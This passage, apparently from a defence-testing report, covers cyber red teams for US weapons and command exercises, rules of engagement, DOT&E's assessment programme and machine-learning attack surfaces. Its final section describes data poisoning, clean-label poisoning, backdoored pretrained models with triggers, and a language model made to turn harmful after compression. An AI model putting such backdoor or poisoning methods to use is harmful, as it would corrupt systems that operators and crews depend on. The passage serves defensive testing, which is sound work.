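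The group was already working for a state, so AI mainly gave it speed and scale. For a weaker attacker, the larger gain may be in skill. An attacker once rated "limited" could now have the kind of custom software that Wells and Hoover reserved for the moderate level. AI helps less with the other things that make an attacker advanced, such as secret documents about a weapon, an agent inside the hangar or a custom radio transmitter. AI has therefore probably narrowed the gap between weak and strong attackers more in attacks on office-style systems than in attacks on a missile's data bus.

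Older test results may therefore need review. If a programme accepted a weakness in 2018 because only a nation state could exploit it, a much less capable group may be able to do so now. Repeating the attack with a current AI model, and recording how much help it needed from the tester, would show whether the old threat grade still holds.

A test plan's definition of an "advanced" attacker should cover speed and the number of simultaneous attacks, as well as skill. In the earlier drone timeline, the defenders disconnected the ground station 15 minutes after an operator reported false video. That is quick against one human attacker, but an automated attacker could break into several other machines in that time. As early as fiscal 2018, DOT&E expected automation and AI to bring simultaneous attacks on important systems and the many others that support them.

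### AI tools for red teams

Automation could also ease the shortage of red teams. In fiscal 2018, DOT&E recommended tools that would automate some attacks, to supplement the teams and allow continuous testing of new systems and live networks. It planned to co-sponsor a demonstration in 2019 that would include automated opposing forces. In fiscal 2025, it still listed AI-based attack and defence among the areas where test teams needed more expertise, which suggests that adoption had not gone far. In the introduction to that year's report, DOT&E also called for investment in ways to emulate enemy systems that use AI.

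Secrecy and safety make it harder for a red team to adopt AI than for a criminal. A team can't send a weapon's network diagrams to a public chatbot. At the 2025 hearing, David Ferris of the AI company Cohere said his firm could install models on networks with no outside connection, where the company never sees the customer's data. Ferris was promoting a product, but such installations would remove one obstacle.

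Getting approval for the tools may be more difficult. Cyber Command's process is supposed to establish that a tool is safe and reliable before a team uses it on a Department network. An ordinary attack program does much the same thing each time, so its developers can test it in a laboratory. An AI agent chooses each step based on what it finds and may choose differently on a second run, so a few laboratory runs without problems are weaker evidence of what it will do on a live network. A team could begin by letting the model write code and suggest attacks while a person approves each action, though this would sacrifice some of the speed the team is trying to imitate.

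AI tools could also improve the records, because they can log every command, target and result as they work. Those logs would give analysts most of what was missing for the Small Diameter Bomb II. The tools could take over routine scanning and password attacks as well, leaving the few specialists more time for radio links and data buses.

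## Rules of engagement and test limitations

A red team's rules of engagement state in writing which machines it may access, which techniques it may use, when it must stop and whom it must inform. An enemy isn't bound by these rules, so each restriction leaves some possible attacks untested. Readers need to know which attacks the rules excluded before they take a test that found few problems as evidence that a system is secure.

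### Who signs the rules

Under DoD's instruction on cyber red teams, every team must get authorisation from the official responsible for the network and follow standing ground rules published by Cyber Command. A team from one service or agency needs Cyber Command's explicit permission to work on another's part of the network. When a red team assesses live networks or takes part in an exercise, the combatant commander for that area also has a say, through a board that approves missions.

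A weapon's test plan contains many of the limits on the test, including the list of forbidden components. If the system is under the Director's oversight, the Director can reject a plan whose restrictions would leave too little evidence.

Tests of some systems need further approvals. OPTEVFOR's red team may work on Navy networks up to Top Secret, but it has to make outside arrangements to test the National Security Agency's Top Secret systems. If a test involves a ship's nuclear propulsion, the Navy's reactor authorities must take part in planning from the start.

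During the attack, the team reports its activity to the headquarters that defends the Department's networks, so that people there can distinguish it from a real intrusion. Trusted agents sign non-disclosure agreements and need permission to reveal when an attack starts or ends, its targets, or the team's addresses and techniques. If one of them warned a defender, the measured detection time would be invalid.

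### Networks and components declared off-limits

OPTEVFOR uses two labels to limit what testers may do to a component. Testers may not scan, touch, access or send messages to an "off-limits" component, or do anything else that could directly change its state. They may pass through a "no strike" component to reach something else, but they don't attack it for its own sake or collect data from it.

Suppose a network switch connects a ship's office computers to its combat system. If the switch is no strike, the test team can still cross it and find out whether an intruder on the office computers could reach the combat system. If the switch is off-limits and there is no other route, the team can't test any attack on the combat system that starts from the office computers, so the test may miss weaknesses in the combat system.

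The programme office, the owner of the ship or aircraft, or an engineer with formal authority over the equipment can declare a component off-limits. They must give a written reason, though a digitally signed email is enough. OPTEVFOR recognises four main reasons:

- effects on real operations, such as an interrupted service or a spill of classified data
- death or injury
- irrecoverable damage to the system or component
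- damage to the surroundings

A lack of spare parts isn't a valid reason for the declaration, and the work of reloading an old or one-of-a-kind item shouldn't be the only reason. But OPTEVFOR concedes that an authority may have other reasons and still has the right to make the declaration, which only that authority can lift.

Navy policy requires the programme to propose another way of evaluating anything it puts off-limits. OPTEVFOR must also record a test limitation if the restriction prevents it from collecting data it needs to reach a verdict. These rules make the gap in testing visible, but they can't guarantee that the alternative will be as informative as an attack.

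### Aircraft, ships and live weapons

OPTEVFOR's team doesn't carry out destructive tests. For example, it may show that it could shut down a ship's cooling pumps, then stop before the equipment overheats. The harm that observers record during an adversarial assessment can therefore be milder than the harm in the written deficiency, which describes what an enemy could go on to do. Readers who consider only the recorded harm may underestimate the danger.

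If the testers stop once they have shown that an enemy could reach the pumps, they also don't learn whether the engineers would have restarted the pumps in time. The testers can ask the engineers or simulate the rest of the attack.

A test attack that changes an aircraft's software could invalidate its approval to fly. Weapons may also have anti-tamper features, which protect secret technology from someone who tries to open or alter the equipment. The red team has to learn how to avoid triggering these features. An enemy who has captured the equipment might trigger them by accident, or deliberately to disable the equipment, and a test that avoids them doesn't show what would happen in either case.

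Testing with a live warhead requires even more caution. Testers could replace it with an inert one and check whether a forged command reaches the firing circuit. If it did, that would be strong evidence that the computer accepts false orders, but weaker evidence that the weapon would detonate, because a later safety device might still stop it.

### Contractor systems and commercial clouds

The Department can't authorise a test attack on someone else's computers unless its contract with the owner permits it. A commercial cloud provider may run military software on the same equipment as other customers' software, and a careless test could disrupt all of those customers, including the military.

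*DoD Cybersecurity Activities Performed for Cloud Service Offerings* (DoD, 2025) calls for all cloud contracts to include independent testing that represents a real threat, by a certified and accredited red team. The contracts must also define the accreditation boundaries and cover licensing for cybersecurity work. For weapons, under DoD's survivability manual, test planners are to advise the programme manager on what to put in the contract, such as physical access to contractors' facilities and laboratories, cloud infrastructure and suppliers' software development environments, as well as access to source code.

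A clean test result covers only the attacks that the rules allowed. For example, a contract might let the team attack a military mapping program and its user accounts, but not the tools that the provider's own administrators use. If the team fails to get in, the program has resisted attacks by outsiders and users, but the test doesn't show what would happen if an enemy stole a provider administrator's password.

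Reusing earlier results can widen this gap. OPTEVFOR suggests that planners consider not testing a program if its host environment has already had an operational cyber test and the program opens no new routes for attack. This saves scarce red team time. But if the earlier test excluded the provider's administrators, both the program and its host environment depend on a part of the system that has not been tested.

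### Short test windows

Time limits a test even when no actions are forbidden. For example, if a ship is available for ten days and the team needs one day to set up, two to check findings from a laboratory and one to restore the ship, that leaves six days for attacks.

A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose a team finds a usable route at a constant rate, on average once in $T$ working days. The chance of finding at least one in $t$ days is

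$$1-e^{-t/T}.$$

Suppose testers searching at a constant rate would take an average of 20 days to compromise a system. They would have about a 26% chance of succeeding in a six-day test, while an equally skilled enemy with 60 days would have a 95% chance. These numbers are invented, and real searches don't proceed at a constant rate, but six days without a successful attack would be weak evidence that such a system could withstand two months of attack.

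If the team takes over the ship on the second day, though, the short test doesn't weaken that finding.

### Removing the malware and restoring the system

After an assessment, the organisation that hosted the red team must reset its network and then notify the headquarters that defends the Department's networks. OPTEVFOR wants the programme for a Navy weapon to discuss restoration with technical authorities and the officials who certify equipment for the fleet before writing the test budget.

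The need to clean up after a test affects which attacks a system's owner will allow. A tester can delete a file from a laptop and compare the disk with a clean copy to check that nothing remains. Malicious code in firmware, the low-level software built into a component, is harder to remove with certainty, so a cautious owner may forbid it. The test then omits one of the methods an advanced attacker would be most likely to use to stay in the system.

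The test results also depend on who removes the red team's changes from the system. The Department of Defense tells operational testers to watch users, maintainers and defenders respond to an attack until they have fully restored the system. The red team has a log of every change it made, which a crew would not have in wartime. If the red team hands over the log too early, the test measures how quickly people can follow a list. It's better to let the crew finish restoring the system and then use the log to check what they missed.

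### Approval and validation of substitutes

When the rules of engagement prohibit an attack, testers can instead use a white card, a laboratory, a cyber range or a computer simulation. OPTEVFOR accepts several reasons for moving a cyber test off the real system: danger to life, damage that would keep a unit from its commitments, loss of certification, unresolved security concerns, and lack of access to the ship or aircraft.

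A laboratory can supplement a live test by letting the team rehearse an attack and make sure that it won't damage the ship. A laboratory can also replace the live test and provide the evidence itself, which OPTEVFOR considers a significant risk to the adequacy of the test. For systems under the Director's oversight, the Navy needs the Director's agreement to either use.

The Department of Defense also requires the Director's approval for any deviation from its survivability procedures on an overseen programme. The Director's office must receive the final plan at least 30 days before a test or a simulation run that will count as evidence. A white card doesn't need a model, but if the testers include it in the plan, the Director can judge it with the rest of it.

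A simulation that replaces a live test has to go through three steps. Verification checks that the developers built the model they intended. Validation checks that it resembles the real system closely enough for its purpose. Accreditation is an official's decision to accept it for that purpose. OPTEVFOR can accredit a cyber laboratory fully, accredit it with limitations or refuse.

Validation is especially difficult for cyber tests. A flight simulator may predict an aircraft's path to within a metre and still contain none of the software errors that would let an intruder into the real aircraft. When a programme compares a laboratory with the real system for OPTEVFOR, it therefore also has to describe how each simulated device or connection changes the system's behaviour and state whether the protection features are switched on.

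The Department of the Air Force's manual on cyber ranges covers their use for testing, training, exercises and experiments. A network built to train defenders may be realistic enough for that purpose but lack the controller that a weapon test needs, so testers have to validate it again for their own use.

### One blocked attack, four substitutes

In the drone example, malware passes from a maintenance laptop to the drone and leads to false video at the ground station. The programme might declare the drone's onboard computer off-limits because a mistake could crash the aircraft near people. The live attack would then have to stop at the laptop, and by itself would show only that an intruder in the hangar can control that laptop.

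| Substitute | What the testers do | Conclusion that remains justified | What they still don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| White card | Assume the malware reached the drone and feed false video to the real crew | How this crew copes if such an attack succeeds | Whether the laptop can infect the drone |
| Laboratory | Connect the laptop to a spare onboard computer | The malware can infect that computer, with that software and those settings | Whether the drones in service match it, and what a crew would do |
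| Cyber range | Release the malware on a copy of the unit's network, repeatedly | How far it spreads on that copy, and which alarms it sets off | Whether the copy omits a barrier or a weakness, and how a crew on a real mission would react |
| Simulation | Vary the weather, timing and length of the false video over thousands of runs | How much surveillance the unit would lose under the stated assumptions | Whether the assumptions about the malware and the crew are right |

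The value of a white card depends on how the controllers use it. They can test detection, response and recovery by secretly feeding in false video, but they can't test detection if they hand the crew a note saying that the video is false.

Suppose the controllers feed in false video on ten missions, and on six of them the crew notices too late. The estimated chance of losing the mission is then 60% if the malware works. If $r$ is the unknown chance that the blocked step succeeds, meaning that malware on the laptop gets onto the drone and alters the video, the overall estimate is $0.6r$. Without evidence about $r$, it could be anything from 0 to 60%. Reporting 60% as the overall risk assumes that the blocked step always succeeds.

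A laboratory test can supply the missing number, the malware's success rate. If the malware works in nine out of ten attempts, the estimate becomes $0.9 \times 0.6 = 0.54$. This is still rough, because with only ten missions the 95% Wilson interval for the crew's failure rate runs from 31% to 83%. Differences between the laboratory and the drone add further uncertainty.

The effects shown to the crew in one test also have to match those the malware produces in the other. The controllers' false video may be smooth, while the real malware's video freezes every few seconds, which a crew would notice sooner. Testers can avoid this mismatch by recording the malware's video in the laboratory and showing that recording to the crew.

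OPTEVFOR considers white cards when it grades a weakness's severity. If the testers had to give themselves an administrator's password, the report should state that an enemy would have to steal one.

### The fiscal 2025 adequacy figures

DOT&E rates whether a test provided enough evidence, separately from whether the weapon did well. In fiscal 2025 it made 26 such evaluations:

| Rating | Evaluations | Share |
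|---|---|---|
| Adequate | 16 | 62% |
| Partly adequate | 6 | 23% |
| Not adequate | 4 | 15% |

The limitations DOT&E listed included networks and subsystems that were closed to cyber testers. But the ratings cover all operational and live fire testing, so the ten shortfalls can't all be attributed to such restrictions. A test can also fall short because there were too few flights or nobody had validated a simulation.

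The red teams may have faced restrictions even in the tests that received the 16 adequate ratings, because a programme can put a minor component off-limits without preventing a conclusion. To show how much the restrictions matter, the office would have to publish a separate adequacy rating for cyber tests and the number of tests in which a restriction prevented a conclusion.

### GAO's 2018 findings and later changes

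GAO's 2018 audit of weapons cybersecurity, which predates most of the current rules, found that testers had often taken control of weapons with fairly simple tools, largely without being noticed. But not every programme had been tested, and the tests didn't cover the full range of threats. Because time was short, teams looked for the easiest way in and didn't explore others.

The audit also found that a simple scan had in some cases shut down parts of a weapon system, and that one test had to stop for safety reasons after a scan. An owner could cite these findings as grounds for banning scans, but a tester could answer that scanning is one of the first things an attacker would do, so a weapon that can't withstand a scan has already failed in an important way.

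Since then, the Department has extended the operational testing requirement to weapons outside the Director's oversight, and the Department of War's February 2026 manual has made developmental cyber testing mandatory. Testing earlier should let programmes find fragile components before a ship's crew depends on them.

DOT&E's fiscal 2025 report confirms that the test limits remain. GAO's 2018 findings are too old to indicate how many weapons are vulnerable today, but they still show why a short or restricted test can miss serious weaknesses.

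### How much freedom should testers have?

Commanders have good reasons to refuse some simulated attacks. The ship in the test may be due to sail, and the network may be carrying real orders. The captain will be held responsible for an injury or a missed deployment, while the benefit of a harder test may go mostly to other ships years later. Programme managers worry about breaking the only available prototype and paying to recertify it.

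Some reasons for limiting tests are weaker than others. A programme manager whose weapon is close to a production decision has little to gain from a damaging discovery. In GAO's audit, programme officials believed their systems were secure and dismissed some test results as unrealistic. Another complaint is that testers are given access that an enemy would have to gain for itself, though this partly makes up for the testers' limited time and money.

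Testers want fewer restrictions because the parts they are forbidden to attack are often the critical ones. Owners are most reluctant to let a red team near equipment that is old, fragile or essential to the mission, which an enemy would also like to attack. If owners exclude such equipment more often than other parts, the test results will make the weapon look more secure than it is.

DOT&E accepts that live testing can't cover every combat situation and wants more use of simulation, provided that testers keep comparing its predictions with physical results. Simulation is a reasonable answer where live testing would put lives at risk, but a poor one where the obstacle is a missing contract clause or a shortage of spare parts, which the programme could have solved years earlier. The Department of Defense already makes programme managers responsible for providing disposable equipment for destructive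 tests of critical parts. A red team with an expendable mission computer can let an attack run to the end without endangering an aircraft or its crew.

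## Cyber assessments of fielded systems during command exercises

An operational cyber test examines a weapon at about the time the Department decides to buy or field it. Afterwards, units connect the weapon to other systems, install updates and replace its operators. DOT&E's Cyber Assessment Program studies networks and systems after such changes by sending red teams and assessors into military exercises. DOT&E reports that the program supported more than 70 events in fiscal 2025.

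Much of this work takes place at the combatant commands, joint headquarters that each direct US forces in one region, such as the Indo-Pacific, or do one job worldwide, such as transport. While a command's staff rehearse a war, a red team attacks the networks they use, and assessors record whether the staff can still run the operation.

### How the Program began

In the fiscal 2003 appropriations bill, Congress told the commands and services to evaluate the security of their information systems under realistic conditions during major exercises. The Director had to report on progress each year. DOT&E's *Information Assurance and Interoperability Evaluations During Combatant Command and Service Exercises* gives the starting budget as $7.6 million. The fiscal 2004 plan called for full attacks in four exercises and smaller efforts in 18 others.

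Red teams worked under heavy restrictions in the early years. In 2011 Admiral Mike Mullen, then Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, ordered every combatant command to assess its critical missions under realistic cyber attack within three years. DOT&E reported that exercise directors then expected red teams to take part, but the commands still severely limited the attacks because they didn't treat cyber defence as a training goal. Budget cuts soon shrank or cancelled exercises.

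In 2013 DOT&E and Pacific Command agreed that one assessment a year was not enough. DOT&E developed the cyber readiness campaign, a series of smaller events that ends in a major exercise, and later extended it to other commands.

### Differences from an acquisition test

In an exercise, assessors study a mission, such as moving troops across the Pacific, and everything the staff use to carry it out, from planning software and chat rooms to radios and cloud storage. Unlike an acquisition test, which concentrates on one system and leads to a verdict on it, the assessment does not end with a ruling on whether the command is "survivable."

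The Director also has less power over an exercise than over an acquisition test, whose plan the office can reject. The office pays for an exercise's red team and for assessors from the operational test agencies and federally funded research centres, but the exercise's directors decide which attacks to allow.

Exercise organisers have a financial reason to limit disruption from cyber attacks. In fiscal 2020, DOT&E put the usual cost of a large exercise at $8 million to $18 million, and that of a cyber assessment at $400,000 to $800,000. If a five-day exercise costs $10 million, an attack that leaves the staff idle for a day wastes about $2 million of training, unless the staff are there partly to practise coping with such a failure.

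### From the first planning conference to the retest

Assessors join the planning at the first conference, while the designers are still working out the scenario, so that they can fit the attack to it and arrange to collect data. In the cycle that DOT&E set out in 2003, a cooperative team searches the networks about six months before the exercise, tells the command what to fix and checks whether it has dealt with earlier findings.

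A readiness campaign adds events before the exercise. Red teams set off sensors so that defenders can adjust them, and senior officers talk through their contingency plans. The red teams can use a cyber range to try attacks that are too dangerous for a live network. They may also break into the command's network early and wait, as a capable enemy would.

During the exercise, the cyber team is part of a larger enemy force. According to the fiscal 2023 edition of DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)*, the leaders of the cyber force help the exercise controllers turn a break-in into a military problem. For example, the red team might steal an administrator's password for the software that schedules tanker aircraft. It could delete the schedule, but the same software may be serving real flights, so the team shows the controllers what it could have done. The controllers then tell the staff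 that six tankers have gone to the wrong place. The staff have to find fuel for the fighters, and the assessors see how long the staff take to suspect an attack.

The damage in this example is simulated with a white card, so the assessors don't learn whether the administrators could have restored the schedule from a backup.

Participants get preliminary feedback soon after the exercise. According to DOT&E's *2024 Annual Report*, the assessors also write a classified report covering the planning, the attack, the analysis and their recommendations. If the command can't repair a fault, the assessors refer it to the developers or sponsors who can.

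The team then checks the repairs. DOT&E calls this sequence "find-fix-verify". In fiscal 2018, the leaders of one major command told senior officials that vulnerabilities might be endangering its missions. DOT&E reported that within 60 days the command had fixed every vulnerability on the list and the assessment team had verified the repairs. That speed was probably unusual, since the command's leaders had made the repairs a top priority. By fiscal 2020, the Program's assessment teams had held a total of 65 events specifically to help fix problems in systems and weapons.

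### Four years of activity

DOT&E sorts the events into categories that have changed slightly over time. The earliest figures below come from the fiscal 2022 edition of DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)*.

| Type of event | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mission effects during exercises | 13 | 15 | 15 | 16 |
| Physical security | 4 | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| Cooperative network assessments, purple teams and tabletops | 11 | 8 | 18 | 12 |
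| Non-kinetic capabilities or offensive cyber processes | 2 | 3 | 15 | 12 |
| Persistent campaigns | 6 | Not listed | 8 | 6 |
| Cyber range events | 1 | 1 | 3 | Not listed |
| Special capabilities and projects | 12 | 17 | 13 | 17 |
| Total | 49 | 50 | 78 | 72 |

The total grew by almost half between fiscal 2022 and 2025, but mission-effect assessments rose only from 13 to 16. Those events come closest to an adversarial assessment, because a staff has to keep a mission going under attack.

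The largest increase was in assessments of non-kinetic capabilities, and part of it came from a change in counting. In fiscal 2023, DOT&E listed six assessments of "non-kinetic fires" among the special projects. Five of the 12 assessments in fiscal 2025 were for Indo-Pacific Command. These assessments mainly concern American means of attack, such as cyber weapons, jamming and operations in space. They help a commander judge whether an American cyber weapon would work, but they are not evidence that American networks would withstand an enemy cyberattack.

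Six of the 17 special projects in fiscal 2025 examined the Joint Fires Network, which is meant to share targeting information among US forces. DOT&E gave the network's developers six reports on possible vulnerabilities, which they could start fixing while the network was still in development. The other projects covered cyber tools (three), Space Command (two), AI and machine learning (one) and unspecified subjects (five).

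### Break-in teams

A close access team tries to get past the fence, guards and locked doors of a secure building and finds out what an intruder could then do to the networks inside. This checks an assumption that planners often make in acquisition tests, that a "nearsider" can reach a network socket.

The nine missions in fiscal 2025 included two at Navy sites and two for Northern Command, which defends North America. The teams found weaknesses at several facilities that would let an intruder go on to attack computers and affect missions. DOT&E then worked with the facilities' owners on ways to reduce the risk.

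DOT&E also wants these teams to record all their reconnaissance, each day's attempts to get in, and every computer system they reach. This record lets a base commander see which unlocked door led to which network. A commander told only that the team got in might hire more guards when the real problem was a badge that still worked after its owner had left.

### Purple teams

A red team normally hides its methods from the defenders. In purple teaming, the two sides work together. The attackers try a technique, the defenders check whether their sensors detected it, and the system's owner makes changes while the attackers are still there to try again. In fiscal 2025, owners made some repairs almost immediately, and local defenders gave DOT&E very favourable feedback.

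Purple teaming resembles the cooperative assessment of a new weapon, except that the defenders act on what they see instead of only recording how they would respond. They can adjust an alarm and immediately see whether it works.

Purple teaming is a good way to improve a defence, but it doesn't measure that defence well because the defenders know that an attack is coming and may know which technique to expect. Assessors need a later exercise, in which the defenders get no warning, to find out whether they would notice the attack on an ordinary shift. DOT&E counts purple team events together with network searches and tabletop discussions, so it is unclear how common purple teaming is.

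### Campaigns that last for months

In a persistent campaign, a red team works on a command's network for months under standing ground rules, instead of negotiating new permission for each exercise. Pacific Command and Northern Command were the first to agree to such rules. By fiscal 2016, these campaigns had found serious vulnerabilities that more than a decade of short exercises had missed.

One campaign in fiscal 2023 lasted about six months and involved three red teams in several parts of the world. The teams chose targets using intelligence about real attackers. They supported two exercises, Pacific Sentry at Indo-Pacific Command and Turbo Challenge at Transportation Command. In such campaigns, the red team running the long-term operation hands its access to the red team playing the enemy in the exercise, so the second team can start from inside the network.

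The long-term team must report critical findings immediately, although a real enemy would keep them secret. Reporting protects the real network, but it can also undermine the exercise, because a command that fixes the vulnerability may also remove the access the red team was saving.

Campaigns can also show how a weakness in one region endangers another. In fiscal 2025, red teams used access gained at commands around the world to prepare and carry out attacks elsewhere. This is hard to reproduce in a test of a single weapon, where testers may usually attack only the system or, at most, its immediate connections.

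The fiscal 2021 edition of DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program* reported that the campaigns at six commands were more "part-time" than persistent because planners and operators were scarce. DOT&E reported six campaigns again in fiscal 2025, but that count doesn't show how many days the teams spent on the networks.

### Radio routes into networks

A radio receiver turns signals into data, so an enemy may be able to attack the software behind an antenna without going through a firewall or physically accessing a computer. In such an attack, the receiver works properly and accepts a malicious message, whereas jamming drowns out the signal.

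DOT&E has studied this problem in aircraft transponders, which help tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones. An enemy who could manipulate transponder messages might make a friendly aircraft look suspicious or an enemy aircraft look safe. After collecting two years of data on the possible effects on missions, DOT&E's teams developed ways to reproduce some of those effects safely in aircraft flying during exercises. Crews could then face the confusion while flying, talking and keeping track of other aircraft.

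In fiscal 2023, relatively simple attacks through radio signals caused critical disruptions to missions. DOT&E did not publicly identify the missions or describe the attacks. The finding still matters because better passwords and office-network sensors would do little against a false message that arrives through an antenna. The fiscal 2025 events covered transponders, military data links, and civil data links.

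### Changes in the defence of networks

Many military networks have become harder for red teams to break into. In fiscal 2016, red teams imitating attackers of moderate or lower skill could routinely get in and stay undetected for long periods. The following year, DOT&E found that defenders did best on small headquarters networks, which typically had at least one defender for every few hundred accounts. Red teams still moved easily through very large networks, such as an Air Force network with about 800,000 users.

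By fiscal 2022, at least two commands had secured their headquarters networks so well that red teams could not break in, or could not move around after the command had given them access. The second result is stronger evidence of security than a failed break-in alone, since it suggests the inner defences worked too.

These headquarters were not typical. DOT&E reported in fiscal 2023 and fiscal 2024 that defenders were stopping more attacks at the edge of the network, but that red teams that got inside generally succeeded and harmed the mission. The two reports use nearly the same words, so they may not independently describe each year's data. In fiscal 2024, DOT&E also found that some weapons and critical infrastructure had no cyber sensors, and that many defenders hadn't learned to adjust their new tools.

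Stronger security designs have also failed because of ordinary mistakes. In one fiscal 2024 assessment of a classified network, poor routine maintenance caused the failure of "Zero Trust" protections, which keep checking users and devices instead of trusting everyone inside the network. In another, the data protection wasn't working because of technical problems with the software.

Red teams reported in fiscal 2025 that gaining and keeping access had become even harder. This is encouraging, though it could partly be due to the teams' shortages of people and tools.

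Navy ships also reported more cyber incidents when red teams attacked them during training before deployment. DOT&E attributed the increase to a Navy defence team working with the ships and to response instructions that the team distributes before each assessment. The extra reports are probably a real improvement, because a commander can't respond to an attack that nobody reports. An assessment without those instructions beforehand would be better evidence of how crews report during a deployment.

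### Problems that acquisition tests miss

Exercises can reveal faults that developed after a system entered service. In fiscal 2018, DOT&E's teams examined decades-old equipment that many people thought was too old to be vulnerable to modern cyber attacks. They found that technology updates, which were not part of the original design or security plan, could give an attacker a way in. Even a thorough test of the original equipment could have missed these weaknesses.

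A system may also become riskier as more people use it, even if the software stays the same, because a single failure could affect many more missions. When the Air Force wanted to extend a centrally provided computer service from a few bases to the whole department, its cyber commander first asked DOT&E to assess the risks. The commander used the findings in deciding to approve the expansion.

The other advantage of exercises is that several organisations have to respond together. In fiscal 2025, assessors found problems in how ships reported and classified incidents, how the services shared intelligence about attacks, and how people reported incidents on highly classified networks. Suppose a ship's crew detects an intruder in ten minutes, but the warning takes two days to reach another ship with the same weakness. A test of the first ship alone would record the fast detection but miss the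 more important delay in warning the second.

### Limits on disruption

Exercises are least useful for judging whether a command could keep operating through a severe cyber attack. Federal News Network reported that in fiscal 2015 DOT&E blamed some of the military's cyber weaknesses on commanders' reluctance to include realistic threats in training. Seven years later, DOT&E said that exercise directors seldom allowed realistic effects, and that it therefore had limited data on whether forces could sustain their missions against an advanced enemy.

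The restrictions have eased somewhat. In fiscal 2025, commands remained cautious about attacks that might interfere with training, but they allowed controlled, low-impact effects. Such attacks can show whether a staff notices that something is wrong, but not whether it could fight for three days without its main network.

Commands have backup plans for such a failure, with alternative and emergency ways of communicating. But in fiscal 2024 DOT&E found that commands seldom fully practised these plans in the major exercises it supported. Without practice, a staff may not discover, for example, that 40 people need to use the emergency satellite phone at once.

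DOT&E has proposed that every major exercise include a "fight-through objective", which would make operating under cyber attack one of the exercise's training goals. This would address commanders' main objection, that the attack takes time away from training, but it wouldn't make it safe to disrupt a network that also carries real orders. DOT&E uses cyber ranges and wargames for some attacks that would be unsafe on live networks, but in a wargame the designers' assumptions determine much of the simulated damage.

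Nuclear command networks have the additional problem that they often lack the capacity to support real operations and a test at the same time. DOT&E has been helping to build a realistic copy of some older systems, which red teams could attack more freely.

### What outsiders can learn

DOT&E gives the detailed findings to the commands and system owners in classified reports. The public gets the number of events and a general account of the results, but not the share of attacks that succeeded, how long defenders took to notice them, or the missions that failed, so outsiders can't calculate whether a typical command did better in fiscal 2025 than in fiscal 2022.

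The sample is also uneven because some assessments take place at a command's request. A command that asks for help may be more interested in security than one that doesn't, but it may also know that it has a problem. These possibilities would bias the results in opposite directions, and the public figures don't show which effect is stronger.

### Models retrained after fielding

An acquisition test of a machine-learning model covers only the version tested. If the developers later retrain the model, the unit may be relying on a version that no operational tester has attacked. An exercise could let a red team test the current model, along with its current data connections and the people who use its results.

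A longer assessment would be more likely to cover a model's retraining. If developers retrain an image classifier every 90 days, a ten-day exercise at a random time would have a one-in-nine chance of including a retraining, while a 180-day persistent campaign would include two. The long-term team could try to get into the storage where new training images accumulate and see whether anyone noticed the intrusion before the next version reached the unit. A close access team could try to enter the room where people label the images.

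Commanders would probably be reluctant to let a red team corrupt real training data, because the damage could outlast the exercise. The team could instead prove it could change the training images, then alter a copy. Engineers could train a separate model on that copy, and the exercise controllers could show that model's mistakes to the staff.

Exercises would be more likely to test some AI models than others. In fiscal 2016, DOT&E noted that most of the fielded systems it examined in exercises were headquarters command systems. A model that sorts intelligence reports for a command's staff fits into that kind of exercise more easily than a model inside a missile, especially if the missile exists only in the exercise's simulation.

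In fiscal 2021, DOT&E planned to look for chances to assess AI tools that the Department was about to send to the commands. In fiscal 2024, a team of DOT&E's advanced operators took part in an initial assessment of Advana, the Department's shared platform for data, analytics and AI. DOT&E labelled two events as AI and machine learning that year and one in fiscal 2025.

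## The attack surface of machine-learning components

To make an ordinary weapon misbehave, an attacker usually has to get into one of its computers or send it a false message. If the weapon contains a trained model, the attacker can also corrupt the training data or mislead the model in the field, for instance by painting a pattern on a lorry's roof.

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) requires live fire tests of AI-enabled systems to include data poisoning, evasion, extraction and interrogation. Testers must also consider how the data, the model and the sensors enlarge the attack surface. The manual concentrates on models that learn from labelled examples, such as image classifiers. It excludes reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and generative AI until methods for testing them mature.

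### Eight places to attack a drone's classifier

The armed drone from the earlier example uses a classifier to sort the vehicles in its video. The table covers that classifier from its first training photographs to its retraining. The last column is an inference from the fact that scanners check for catalogued software flaws, which do not include misleading photographs.

| Point of attack | Access the attacker needs | What a conventional scan would notice |
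|---|---|---|
| Data collection and labelling | A vehicle to put in front of the camera, or an account in the labelling software | Flaws in the labelling computers, but not a wrong label or a staged scene |
| Outside datasets and pretrained models | The ability to publish or change files on a public site | Perhaps known malware in a file, but not harmful pictures or weights |
| Training computers | An account at the developer or its cloud provider | Missing patches and default passwords, but not an altered training program |
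| Model files and software libraries | Write access to the storage, the update route or a library's source code | Old libraries with known flaws, but not a model with hidden behaviour |
| Conversion to the onboard processor | Access to the conversion software, or knowledge of how it works | An outdated converter, but not a change in the model's answers |
| Sensors and data links | For a sensor, an object in its view; for a link, a transmitter or a place on the network | Nothing in the scene, and flaws in the link only if the scanner can communicate with it |
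| Operator display | A foothold in the ground station | Flaws in the ground station, but not a false label in a valid message |
| Feedback into retraining | Influence over what the drones record or what the operators correct | Flaws in the storage computers, but not misleading examples |

**Data and labels.** An attacker who can change the labels on training pictures might mark one type of missile launcher as lorries. Without that access, an attacker may alter or stage the pictures and let honest staff label them correctly. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, calls this clean-label poisoning. It typically takes more altered pictures, but checking the labels will not reveal it.

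Developers can save time by using public data or a pretrained model, which someone else has trained on a large general dataset. Large datasets are often lists of links to pictures on other people's servers, so a picture can change after someone has checked the list. An attacker with little money could control part of some public datasets. A pretrained model can contain a backdoor, which changes the model's answer whenever a chosen pattern, the trigger, appears in the input. Some backdoors remain after the developer retrains the model's last few layers on clean data.

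An intruder on the training computers could alter the training program, the model's structure or even the random number generator without touching the training data. A cryptographic fingerprint can show that nobody has replaced the model file since the developer approved it, but not that the approved model was sound.

A drone's processor has much less memory and power than a data centre, so engineers often compress the model it runs, for instance by storing the weights as 8-bit whole numbers instead of 32-bit decimals. The loss of precision can make the model easier to mislead. Researchers have also shown that an attacker can prepare a language model that looks harmless at full precision and becomes harmful after compression. A test of the uncompressed model would miss both problems. The Department of Defense requires evaluators to consider the effects of compression and conversion where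 they apply.

**Sensors and the display.** An attacker can paint a roof to change what the drone's camera records, or break into the data link and alter the picture afterwards. They may also try to slow the model down with inputs that take unusually long to process, which Vassilev and colleagues call an energy-latency attack. If the drone is following a moving car, a two-second delay could make a correct answer useless.

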